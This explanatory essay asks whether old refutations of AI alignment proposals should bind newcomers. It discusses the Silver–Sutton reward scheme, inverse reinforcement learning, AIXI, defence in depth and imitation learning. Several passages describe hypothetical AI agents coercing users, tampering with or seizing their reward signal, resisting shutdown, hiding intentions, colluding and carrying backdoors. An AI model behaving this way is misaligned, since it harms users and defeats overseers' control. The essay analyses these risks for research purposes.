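# Whether earlier refutations of alignment proposals should bind newcomers

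## What is the complaint against newcomers to AI alignment?

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, including when a system is more capable than they are. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) describes the technical part of the problem as working out what source code to write, and what to train the machine on, if you want it to try to do X or to care about Y for its own sake. For about twenty-five years, people have proposed answers and others have argued that those answers fail. Researchers who know these older exchanges complain that newcomers keep proposing ideas that were refuted long ago. If they are right, a good deal of talent is being wasted, but if the old refutations were too hasty, the complaint may be driving people away from good ideas.

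An alignment proposal describes a method for making an AI system fully or partly aligned. David Silver and Richard Sutton published one in 2025. They are two of the best-known researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. In their proposal, a user asks for something like better fitness, and a neural network converts the request into a reward calculated from the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and the network adjusts the reward to correct any problems.

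A refutation is any argument, proof or experiment meant to show that a proposal fails, whether or not it succeeds in showing that. In a refutation of Silver and Sutton, Byrnes remarks that an AI rewarded based on a wearable step tracker could take the tracker off the user and attach it to a paint shaker.

### From a few writers to a profession

Most of the early refutations came from a small group of writers at or associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and which was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Many of them met on LessWrong, a discussion forum that grew around Yudkowsky's essays. They did most of this work between about 2001 and 2018, and for much of that time nobody could build or test the machines they were arguing about.

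In *What just happened?*, a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021 gives a critical account of how the work then moved elsewhere. Paul Christiano had been active on LessWrong since 2010 and was doing significant alignment research by 2013. He came to argue that researchers should plan for "prosaic" AI, meaning very capable systems built with existing techniques and no fundamentally new idea about intelligence. Around the time OpenAI was founded, the field began to turn towards experiments. By about 2018, Christiano and others at OpenAI and DeepMind had proposed three schemes for supervising systems too capable for unaided people to judge. The same researchers went on to train language models on human feedback, and ChatGPT inherited ideas and techniques from that work. On this account, the distinction between alignment research and making AI more capable lost most of its meaning in the process.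 Christiano has defended the work on human feedback, so that verdict is contested, but the jobs had clearly moved to OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and universities followed.

Counts of alignment researchers are poor. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay now some years old, repeats an estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers. Byrnes estimates that more than 90% of the people working on alignment now concentrate on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's first GPT model appeared only in 2018, so although some of these people will have switched from older topics, most current researchers probably arrived after the early arguments and took no part in them.

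### Wentworth's figures

In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*, John Wentworth (2022), an alignment researcher who posts on LessWrong as johnswentworth, put numbers on the complaint. Alignment research had plenty of funding by September 2022, and some people asked why funders did not pay nearly everyone who wanted to try. They reasoned that, as in venture capital, a few projects produce most of the value and nobody can pick them out in advance, so a funder should make many independent bets. Wentworth replied that the bets are not independent, because most newcomers start from the same handful of ideas.

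Wentworth guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some way of using AI to align AI, such as training a system to interpret another system's internals, find the flaws in another system's plan, or help people design an aligned AI. Newcomers who know less of the standard argument tend to propose training on human feedback, or fixing problems as they turn up until none are left. People with a taste for theory, or a background in older kinds of AI, reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches what people do and infers the reward function that would explain it. Some arrive at the cooperative version (CIRL), a game in which a human and a machine share one reward function and only the human knows what it is. Wentworth's own first idea, which he counts among the bad ones, was a variant of CIRL that he worked out in notes from about 2016–17 and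 posted in 2020.

He estimates that most newcomers take about five years to get from their first bad idea to work on something plausibly useful. He had spent about five years on related problems about agency before he came to alignment, and thinks this saved him only three or four. He expects people to move faster if they argue with colleagues who see the problem very differently, and more slowly if they are deep in the technical details of a single approach. One commenter said this sounded like a description of an academic department, and another replied that at least a dozen universities and research centres were already building one.

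Wentworth calls his impressions subjective and tentative, and says that the five-year figure rests on very limited data. He should be taken at his word. He does not say how many newcomers he had in mind, though he had trained about a dozen that summer. "Plausibly useful" is also his own judgement, so the five years partly measure how long newcomers take to agree with him about what is useful. If one of the bad ideas is better than he thinks, a person who sticks with it and makes it work would show up in his reckoning as a slow learner. The claim that newcomers converge on a few ideas seems to me sturdier than either number

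, because it needs only a tally of first suggestions and no verdict on their quality. Even so, it remains one mentor's impression.

Yudkowsky had voiced a wearier version a few months earlier, in a long list of reasons he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. He wrote that people come to him with different ideas of why humanity would survive, that each wants a different point dealt with first, and that some get loudly upset when he starts elsewhere. After several failed attempts at a well-organised answer, he gave up and published the disorderly list instead. He compared the situation to that of young engineers in any field, who ignore the cynical veterans, fail, and become veterans themselves. This cycle does no great harm where people survive their failures. In alignment, he argued, the first major failure may leave nobody alive to learn from it, so newcomers have to acquire the veteran's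 pessimism in advance. This argument assumes that the decisive test comes only once. Researchers who expect AI to improve gradually, with smaller disasters as warnings, doubt that assumption, and without it trial and error looks like an ordinary way to train people.

### When the newcomer is famous

A newcomer to alignment can be celebrated elsewhere in AI. Silver worked on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and Sutton helped found modern reinforcement learning. Byrnes, who works full-time on aligning reinforcement learning agents, agrees with them that such agents may well be the future of AI, but he thinks their plan for controlling the agents would end in disaster.

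Byrnes argues that an AI rewarded for the user's fitness can collect more reward by forcing the user to exercise under threat of death, and by preventing anyone from switching it off. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward does not help, because the AI can then force or manipulate the user into reporting satisfaction. Silver and Sutton's second layer, which uses feedback to choose among many possible reward functions, does not help either if every available function leads to dangerous behaviour. Today a programmer who sees an agent misbehave can stop it, change the reward and try again, but Byrnes argues that this fails once an agent plans well enough to foresee the interruption and hide its intentions until no one can interrupt it.

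His criticism is an instance of the complaint because he says researchers understood nearly all of this fifteen years ago. He cites Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper "Learning What to Value" as evidence that the flaws were already well known, and concludes that Silver and Sutton are "not actually trying". He had written one earlier reply of this kind, to Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks.

The objection is strong against the proposal as written, since user feedback is one more signal that a capable agent could tamper with. The charge of not trying is harder to support, because Silver and Sutton offered their scheme as a sketch of one possible approach, and Silver said in a podcast that he did not claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained. Byrnes acknowledges that he has no working plan either, although he thinks a solution probably exists.

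Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, ran into a similar response. In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that any smart AI agent will quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). The early critics had argued much the same. Hinton added his own remedy, which was for developers to give AI something like maternal instincts, because a mother under the control of her baby is the only model we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. In an interview for TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he said he had held this view for only a few months. TechCentral.ie (2026) noted that he was still expanding on it on Canadian radio in February 2026.

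Futurism's *Mommy Issues* called Hinton's maternal-instinct theory strange. A more instructive response came in the LessWrong comments under *Should we align AI with maternal instinct*, a post by a mother of two who described herself as an outsider to AI. She argued that maternal instinct wears out, fades and sometimes turns into domination, and that alignment should rest on building and repairing trust. One commenter called Hinton's suggestion "a failure to think the next thought". Another allowed that an AI with a healthy mother's attitude to us might not be a terrible idea, but said that nobody could come close to hitting that target precisely enough. Commenters then raised the same difficulty with her own idea, asking how anyone would build an AI that is certain to stick to such principles.

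These forum comments are not a worked critique, but they do point out that Hinton named a target and gave no method for reaching it. They also show how unsettled the list of "refuted" ideas is. One commenter advised the poster to read about CIRL, which Wentworth lists among the standard bad ideas. Byrnes himself is trying to find out what in the human brain's reward system makes kindness feel good for its own sake, hoping that something similar would work in a machine. This is close to Hinton's suggestion, except that Byrnes treats the missing method as a research problem.

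### The case for a fresh sheet of paper

Some observers draw the opposite lesson and say that alignment theory should start over. They point out that most of its arguments and thought experiments date from before deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) became popular around 2012, or from before their proponents took it seriously. Ideas about alignment seem to have changed surprisingly little since then, even though ideas about how AI works have changed a great deal, and these observers have seen few explanations of why the old alignment ideas should still apply. They want newcomers to study current systems without deferring to earlier work, and to do so outside the social circle that produced it.

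They have a point that anyone who applies an argument about one kind of machine to another must give a further reason. Byrnes says we can largely take a language model's kindness at face value, with some caveats, because the model gets its habits from human text. He denies this for agents that learn mainly from reward. So an objection from 2011 may be sound for Silver and Sutton's agents but misleading about a chatbot.

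But an argument's age is a poor guide to which systems it applies to. The paint-shaker objection applies to any system that is good at raising a measurable signal, including systems built since 2012. Silver and Sutton also illustrate a risk of starting afresh. They wanted to move beyond language models, and their new design brought back the kind of agent that the older arguments were about.

### Three complaints and three kinds of obligation

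People often treat three complaints about newcomers as one: that they waste their own effort, that they all make the same bet, and that they falsely reassure others. Wentworth's five years concern wasted effort, where a newcomer spends time on an approach that a day's reading would have shown to be a dead end. This complaint holds only if the approach really is a dead end, and the loss is smaller if the newcomer learns something from trying it.

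Correlated effort undermines the venture capital analogy, even if the popular idea is a good one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that funders back 100 projects and each has a 2% chance of success. If the projects are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If 75 of them pursue a single idea and succeed or fail together, the funders have only 26 separate bets, and the chance falls to about 41%. Real projects within a family of ideas differ from one another, so the true loss would be smaller. Spreading people across more ideas would fix the problem, and it doesn't require proof that the popular idea fails.

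Byrnes's main worry about Silver and Sutton is that a plausible plan from famous researchers can falsely reassure developers and the public that the problem is under control, even if nobody spends an hour working on it. He wanted their paper to present such agents as a danger with no known remedy, but he offers no evidence of how much such plans actually reassure people. Hinton is an awkward example, since Rogelberg also reports that he gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI displaces and wipes out humanity.

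The claim that a refutation binds a newcomer is also ambiguous. It can mean, from weakest to strongest, that the newcomer should know of the refutation, answer it before going on, or leave the idea alone. Under the weakest meaning, Silver and Sutton would have had to read Dewey's paper or something like it. Under the second, they would have had to write down a reward function and explain why an agent would not seize the step tracker, and under the strongest, drop the scheme.

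Byrnes wants Silver to answer by publishing pseudocode for the reward function and letting others look for holes in it. Wentworth comes closer to the strongest demand when he says, in a comment under his post, that most people should ignore ideas that look unlikely to work and leave them to one or two others. Yet he also gives his trainees little direct feedback on their ideas, because he does not want them to defer to him. Supporters of starting fresh would hardly require newcomers even to know the earlier refutations.

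The complaints do not all support the same demand. The danger of false reassurance is a reason to answer a refutation before anyone relies on the plan, but people can still explore the idea in the meantime. Crowding is a reason for many newcomers to work on something else, whether or not the refutation is sound. Only wasted effort is a reason to abandon an idea because someone has refuted it, and that reason is only as strong as the refutation. A newcomer who abandons the idea without checking the refutation is deferring, or adopting a view because of who holds it, and is relying on the person who dismissed the idea to have been right.

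## What does a refutation of an alignment proposal prove?

What a newcomer loses by deferring to a refutation depends on what it proves. Critics of alignment proposals have used at least six kinds of argument, which rule out very different things.

A theorem holds for any machine that meets its assumptions, and the only way around it is to change an assumption. A thought experiment is easier to produce and proves less. Examples include Byrnes's paint shaker and the AI that is rewarded for human smiles and so mass-produces smiling faces. One such case is enough to refute the claim that a method always works, but it doesn't show how often the method would fail or whether the machines people build will resemble the imagined one.

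Other critics object that a proposal leaves out the hard part. Yudkowsky, for example, objected that advocates of AI that only gives advice had not specified how it would understand its user or explain its plans. If the objection is correct, the proposal is not yet a method. But the objection no longer applies once somebody supplies the missing part, and it gives no reason to think that doing so is impossible.

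A critic may also concede that a method works today but deny that it will work on more capable systems. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, discuss this objection to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a system's outputs and developers train the system to earn high ratings. Raters would want to reward only true statements, but past some level of capability they could not tell which statements are true. This rules out RLHF as a complete solution for systems above that level but not for weaker ones, and nobody knows exactly where the level lies.

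Someone who raises an objection from competition accepts that a method is safe but predicts that developers will abandon it. Dung and Mai's example is a rule that nobody may build anything more capable than the AI of 2010. Systems that weak could not cause a catastrophe, but many developers would break the rule because they would gain so much by doing so. What developers give up to make a system safe is usually called a safety tax. This kind of objection depends on laws, budgets and rivalries, so a change in any of them can overturn it without a new technical idea.

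Experimental results apply most directly to the systems tested. Dung and Mai cite 2024 work by Hubinger and colleagues on language models with a "backdoor", a hidden habit of misbehaving whenever the prompt contains a certain trigger. RLHF, training on good examples and adversarial training together failed to remove it. This refutes the claim that standard training reliably removes misbehavior from a model. But the researchers planted the backdoor themselves, so the result doesn't show whether a model would acquire such a habit on its own.

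### A theorem about inferring what people want

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves a theorem about inverse reinforcement learning, one of the standard first ideas on Wentworth's list. People make mistakes, so a machine that learns from watching them has to infer both a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function scores every action in every situation, and the planner turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill and bias. The machine observes only the policy π, which is what the person does in each situation, and looks for a pair with p(R) = π.

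Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof takes one line: let p be the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Watching for longer does not help, because they already assume that the machine knows the policy perfectly.

Nadia, an invented person, faces two choices. In the evening she can set an alarm for six or leave it off, and if it rings she can get up or press snooze. She sets the alarm and then presses snooze. At least five pairs fit this behaviour exactly.

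| Reading | What Nadia wants | How she plans | What a machine serving that wish would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleepy | To be up at six | Well in the evening; half asleep, she presses snooze whatever she wants | Get her out of bed |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Sets the alarm and presses snooze whatever she wants | Nothing in particular |
| Literal | To set the alarm and to press snooze, each for its own sake | Perfectly | Set the alarm and press snooze for her |
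| Perverse | To avoid doing either of these things | Always picks the worst action | Stop her setting the alarm or pressing snooze |
| Reversed | Not to be up at six | In the evening she works against her own wishes; half asleep, she presses snooze whatever she wants | Keep her in bed |

Asking Nadia does not settle the matter by itself, because her answer is one more action that a planner can account for in the same way as the others. A machine that picks the wrong reading may also do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow an earlier result on regret, the gap between the reward a policy earns and the most any policy could earn. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the worst possible regret.

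Most people would pick the sleepy reading and reject the others as contrived. The paper's main claim is that a machine cannot reject them for being complicated. The paper measures complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Any pair that fits Nadia's behaviour can generate it, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The indifferent, literal and perverse readings are each that program plus a line or two, so they are close to the minimum length. The reversed reading is the sleepy one with two minus signs, so the two are nearly the same length, and a preference for simplicity cannot separate Nadia's goal from its opposite.

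These steps are solid, given a reasonable programming language. The further claim that the sensible reading is longer than the contrived ones is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with the detail in human bias (irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine), disagreement between and within cultures about what is rational, and the long failure to find a formula. One critic replied that similar reasoning would count against simplicity in physics, where a bare list of events could replace the laws of nature. The sensible pair may be complicated and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. One of the paper's authors agreed that this half of the argument has much weaker formal support, but said the reversed pair is a problem either way.

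### What the theorem leaves open

If we assume that people generally act to get what they want, we can rule out the indifferent, perverse and reversed readings. The sleepy and literal readings remain, and choosing between them requires a further assumption, such as that half-asleep people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that no amount of observed behaviour can supply them. They add that people judge each other's wishes all the time and often agree, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

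Another way to avoid the problem is to use evidence other than behaviour. In the paper's example, Alice has a full house at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and be judging his hand from the cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be judging his hand from his confident manner. Both explanations fit her call, even though the two rewards are exact opposites. An observer could tell which is right by looking at the procedure in her head, if they could tell what its parts stand for.

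Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much an assumption about competence helps. They simulated people with various biases, such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, moving around small grids on which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. A neural network then tried to learn the planner and the rewards together. When the researchers started the network as a near-perfect planner, an agent pursuing the inferred rewards collected 86% of the maximum on average. Without that start, it collected about 3%. Yet the network without that start predicted behaviour better. For simulated people with no bias, it predicted 72% of moves on new grids, against 64% for the network that started as a near-perfect planner. It had found a planner and rewards that together fitted the behaviour well, but had learned almost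 nothing about what the people wanted, which the theorem implies can happen.

The test used toy problems, and Shah and colleagues assumed that a person has the same biases in every task, which they call a very strong assumption. The method's network also made planning errors that outweighed the benefit of learning biases.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how accurate a model of human behaviour has to be, using the three models that researchers use most. They proved that all three are highly sensitive to some errors, including misjudging how steeply people discount the future. They judge accuracy by the worst case, which they admit is a demanding standard, so a method could do better in practice than their proofs guarantee. Together, these results rule out learning people's values from behaviour alone. A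 newcomer can still pursue inverse reinforcement learning, but has to state an assumption about human error and show that the method still works when the assumption is slightly wrong.

### An exact design and an exact objection

The theorem covers a whole family of methods, whereas the best-known objection to AIXI concerns one formula. Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, presents it in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* as a possible mathematical definition of AI. Nobody can run it, because it would need unlimited computing power. It considers every program q that would have produced the agent's experience so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. Leaving out the planning of later steps, it chooses the action a that maximises

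Σ_q 2^(−length of q) × (future reward that q predicts after a).

Reward appears here only as a number arriving on an input channel. Suppose a person delivers it by pressing a button. Once the agent has learned enough about the world, it will predict more reward if it controls the button itself, and no term in the sum penalizes taking the button. Yudkowsky wrote in 2012 that Hutter realized, after discussion with MIRI's staff, that AIXI would kill its users and seize the button. He called Hutter a rare exception and said that most designers respond to such a demonstration by saying they meant something else.

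Hutter's publications suggest a more gradual story. According to Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hutter's 2005 book already discussed the possibility that AIXI would manipulate or threaten people for reward. Hutter listed the same behaviour in his own review, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012). He also considered whether AIXI would hack its reward system, as a person does by taking drugs, and answered "Likely no", because an early death would cut the long-term reward, though he referred the reader to another paper on the point. By 2021 Hutter had co-written a review of the arguments that agents like AIXI would seek unlimited power, including power over people (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, 2021).

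In that paper, Cohen and colleagues also offer a repair. They describe a variant of AIXI that, in a special setup, relies on a human mentor less and less often. It eventually learns that nothing it does in the outside world affects its reward, so it has no reason to interfere there. The proof needs a formal assumption, which they examine with experiments. AIXI's exactness also exposed a different weakness. AIXI was supposed to have the highest possible score on a certain measure of intelligence, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) showed that changing the programming language used to define simplicity can bring its score close to the lowest possible.

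In each case critics could point to the part of the mathematics that failed, and in one case the designer helped replace it. With a vague proposal, critics first have to guess what its author meant. If the author then says "that's not what I meant", this may be an evasion, but it may also be true, in which case the critics have refuted only their own reconstruction.

### Must an idea be guaranteed to work?

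Few alignment proposals are as exact as AIXI, so people usually have to judge them on weaker grounds. In the comments under Wentworth's 2022 post, a user called moridinamael worried that researchers reject ideas because they aren't guaranteed to work, when they should reject only ideas that are guaranteed to fail. If it turns out that no idea comes with a guarantee, the field would be left with underdeveloped ideas that people dropped as soon as someone thought of a way they might fail. The commenter gave no example of this happening, so the remark is only a warning. It applies most directly to thought experiments, where a single bad case is enough to reject an idea.

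Wentworth replied that people confuse being guaranteed with being robust. He argued that advanced AI will bring surprises, and that a method that breaks at the first one is certain to fail in practice. For example, a method with a hypothetical 90% chance of surviving each of 20 independent surprises has only a 12% chance of surviving them all (0.9²⁰). He also thinks newcomers answer objections too narrowly, replying that the particular failure is unlikely without asking what wider class it belongs to. Byrnes's objection is an example, because fixing the step tracker to the user's wrist would defeat the paint shaker, but the agent could still tamper with the software that counts the steps.

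This is a strong reason not to rely on a fragile method, but a much weaker reason to stop developing one, because first versions are rarely robust. If people can repair the method after each surprise, the 12% figure no longer applies. The disagreement therefore depends on whether Yudkowsky is right to assume that the decisive test happens only once.

Wentworth also replied that people ask for an official experiment when the world already contains plenty of evidence about close analogues. Quintin Pope, another commenter, thought this far too confident. He argued that reasoning correctly is very hard even with many experiments and nearly impossible with none, and that alignment researchers often dismiss useful ideas for the wrong reasons. He agreed that rewarding an agent for making you smile is a terrible idea and would probably fail, but complained that nobody had given a clear, mechanistic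 reason why it must. Wentworth answered that in such a young field nobody will prove beyond doubt that an idea works or that it fails. He thought this lack of proof hardly matters for decisions, which is why he advised most people to leave unlikely ideas alone.

Wentworth is right that nobody needs a proof to choose a project. But a low chance of success is not enough to decide the choice either, since the value of an attempt also depends on the resources it takes, what success would be worth and how many people are already trying. Knowing the mechanism by which a proposal fails is useful even to someone who does not want certainty. Cohen and colleagues knew what to change because critics of AIXI had shown that the trouble came from a reward channel within the agent's reach. If a critic says only that an idea looks unlikely to work, the next researcher does not know what to change and cannot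 tell when a new kind of system has made the verdict out of date.

Radford Neal asked what happens if the refutation is wrong. A newcomer suggests an idea, a more experienced person says it won't work because of Y, and the newcomer moves on, when the field may have needed someone to notice that Y was mistaken. Neal thought this was less likely in conversation with a mentor than when a newcomer reads the dismissal in a paper. Wentworth denied that he worked this way and said he wanted people to look for holes in their own plans. This answers the worry about deference but not Neal's main point, because finding holes in a plan is different from finding holes in an objection. The reply to Armstrong and Mindermann found a hole in an objection. It left the theorem intact but showed that part of the conclusion rested on a conjecture. However, Neal gave no examples of his own, and his argument doesn't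 show how often old refutations contain such flaws.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, doubted that some of the ideas on Wentworth's list could be refuted. He thought it reasonable to work on training one AI to interpret another or to find faults in its plans, although nobody yet knew how to make this succeed. He called such suggestions entire research topics rather than solutions. A critic can show that one version of a topic fails, but would need something like a theorem to rule out every version.

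### Methods that fail in different circumstances

The arguments so far have assessed each proposal as if it had to prevent disaster alone. Nuclear engineers instead combine several protections, each of which can fail, and call this defence in depth. Dung and Mai calculate that a single method with a 1% chance of failure leaves a 1% chance of disaster, while ten methods that each fail 10% of the time, independently, all fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the ten always fail together, the chance of disaster is 10%, the same as with only one of them.

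Real methods would fall somewhere in between, and even one shared weakness limits how much adding methods can reduce the risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that some condition has a 5% chance of arising and defeats every method at once. Then the chance of disaster cannot fall below 5%, however many methods developers add. An intelligent opponent raises the risk further, because it can look for a weakness that all the methods share.

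Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven general conditions under which a method might fail. These include a high safety tax, sudden jumps in capability, systems that learn early to feign good behaviour, collusion between systems, and training that generalises in dangerous ways. They found the most overlap among the three methods that are cheapest to adopt:

- RLHF
- a version of it in which an AI supplies the feedback, following written principles
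- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger system

All three methods start from the same standard way of building language models and rely on answers being easier to judge than to produce. A developer who combines them therefore gets less protection than three independent methods would give.

The most promising pair in the study is debate and representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find the internal patterns that go with a trait such as honesty and adjust them. A system that feigns good behaviour could fool representation engineering, but debate might expose it. Representation engineering, unlike debate, does not depend on the debaters refraining from collusion. Both could still fail if the system generalises badly from its training. Of the seven methods,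 only Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals, does not share this weakness, and Dung and Mai expect its safety tax to be high.

As they acknowledge, their analysis is exploratory. They reasoned about which conditions would defeat which methods and did not measure any failures. Their treatment of iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier parts for AI helpers, is also uneven. They say it has very few failure conditions, yet say elsewhere that it may be prone to deception and collusion. They also don't know whether debate works in practice or can be combined with current training. But their approach changes what one should ask of a refutation. Someone who hopes that RLHF will be sufficient needs to know whether it fails on systems that people cannot judge, while someone who wants it as one protection among several needs to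 know whether the others fail on those systems too.

A refuted method can also lead to a better one. One commenter on alignment research gave the example of public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of a secret key can read it. Attackers broke all the earliest schemes put into use, but those schemes became the basis of later, secure ones. In textbook RSA, for instance, a message always turns into the same ciphertext, so an eavesdropper who guesses the message can check the guess by encrypting it. Adding randomness before encryption removes this weakness.

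Cryptographers took decades to work out what "secure" should mean. Under one modern definition, an attacker chooses two messages, sees the encryption of one of them, and may then have any other ciphertext decrypted. The scheme counts as secure only if the attacker still can't guess which message was encrypted meaningfully better than chance. The first successful attacks on public-key encryption were a good reason for banks to stop using the broken schemes, but not for researchers to abandon public-key encryption.

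The commenter who compared alignment to cryptography worried that the same process could take longer than the time available, because alignment concepts are harder to define and the experiments are harder to run. In the meantime, methods that are only roughly right might do more harm than having none, by making people feel safe enough to build and deploy more capable AI.

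## Were the early objections to imitating humans right?

A machine that only copies people avoids the problem in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because it never has to work out which actions were mistakes. If Nadia sets her alarm and then presses snooze, her imitator does the same. Imitation is attractive as an alignment proposal mainly because the imitator should be no more dangerous than the person it copies, though it may also be no more useful.

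Imitation learning means training a system to reproduce recorded human behaviour. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, works like this:

1. Record people at work, noting each situation and what the person did next.
2. Train a model to predict the next action, by adjusting it to give a higher probability to what the person actually did.
3. Put the model in a new situation and carry out the action it predicts.
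4. Show it the situation that results, and repeat.

For a self-driving car, the situation is the view of the road and the action is a turn of the wheel. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). The probability of a whole text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) treat training on next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning.

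Training AI to imitate humans was already common before chatbots. In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) called imitation a dominant way of training, since translation systems copy human translators and object recognition systems copy the people who label pictures.

### How small errors add up

A driving model trained by behaviour cloning learns only from situations that good drivers get into. If it drifts towards the verge, its view of the road is one that was rare in its training, so it is more likely to make another mistake. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound in this way, and gave a bound on the loss in performance that grows with the square of the task's length.

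*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition. Suppose the copy errs with probability ε at each step, and after its first error it is lost for good. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it spoils the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Adding this up over a task of T steps gives a cost of roughly εT²/2, as long as εT is small. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected costs are:

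| Steps in the task | Steps spoiled if the copy recovers at once | Steps spoiled if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

Doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the damage in the last column. Rohatgi and colleagues write that some researchers, including LeCun, have suspected that this is a fundamental limit on systems that write one token at a time.

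The objection depends mostly on the assumption that the copy never recovers from a mistake. One remedy is to let the copy act and have an expert say what they would have done in each situation it reaches, so that it learns to correct its own mistakes. If mistakes are easy to correct, the total error then grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

The square law does not always hold, even when no expert is on hand. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied training with the logarithmic loss, the usual measure for language models, which penalises a model more the less probability it gave to what the expert did. They proved that the number of demonstrations needed does not have to grow with the length of the task. Their result assumes that some setting of the model can match the expert exactly, that the model uses the same parameters at every step,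 and that the total reward at stake stays within a fixed range. They also trained models to copy a simulated walker and an Atari player, and the copies did no worse on longer tasks. The results for text generation were similar but less clear-cut.

No real model can match the distribution of text on the internet, so the first assumption fails for language models. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that errors can then grow with length again, even when a good model is available, because training to predict one token at a time may not find it. Every training method that adds up a separate loss for each step has this weakness in the worst case. The problem may be even worse for robots. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions vary smoothly, like the force of a grip, errors can compound exponentially with the length of the task, and that longer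 demonstrations do not help.

Compounding error is therefore a good reason to distrust long runs of unsupervised imitation, but it gives little reason to expect that imitation can't produce anything useful. The best-known objections from alignment researchers were based on other arguments.

### Four rounds of objections

Around 2015, Christiano considered a "copycat" AI that predicts what its user would do and does it. In *Against mimicry* he called the idea more sensible than it looks but seriously flawed. The great advantage of such an AI would be that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", which rules out elaborate schemes for taking over the world. But this guarantee holds only for an exact copy, and the copy will never be exact because machines and people have different abilities.

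In his example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as a person does. Since the person never stacks slowly, the robot matches human behaviour best by failing every time. The user wants it to stack the blocks slowly, which no human demonstrator did.

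Christiano also suggested a fix in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. Hugh, a human, performs the task while trying to look like Arthur, an AI. Arthur tries to look like Hugh, and a second AI, Eva, guesses which is which. Hugh would presumably learn to stack the blocks in ten seconds, giving Arthur something it can copy. The scheme works only for tasks that both can do in the same way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the scheme gives them no way to move, because neither can copy the other.

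In 2018, Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's larger plan to combine many imitations of people into something more capable than any of them. Yudkowsky agreed that an exact imitation of a good person would be as safe as that person, and found this exciting. His main objection was that imitating a person exactly is harder than surpassing one. A person is far smarter than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. By the same reasoning, an AI that could imitate a person exactly would have to be much smarter than people, so its makers would already have built a dangerous system.

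An inexact copy of a human might hide things in its work. Yudkowsky imagined asking for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and getting one that also makes the computer's memory send out mobile phone signals. An honest programmer would not add this, so neither would an exact copy of one. But if the copy is only good enough to pass for human in conversation, nothing rules out additions that people cannot detect. Christiano agreed that nobody could rely on perfect imitation, and hoped to catch such additions by other means. He wanted a design whose imperfect copies would be incompetent but not hostile. Yudkowsky still thought the plan would not work as it stood, but he recommended giving Christiano as much money as Christiano could use.

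Michael Cohen, later a co-author of the repair to AIXI, returned to imitation in 2019, when he proposed recording households of people at a computer and training a system to predict their keystrokes. Many fast copies of the system might then help prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. In a later version, the system handed control back to the people whenever it expected to learn a lot from their next action.

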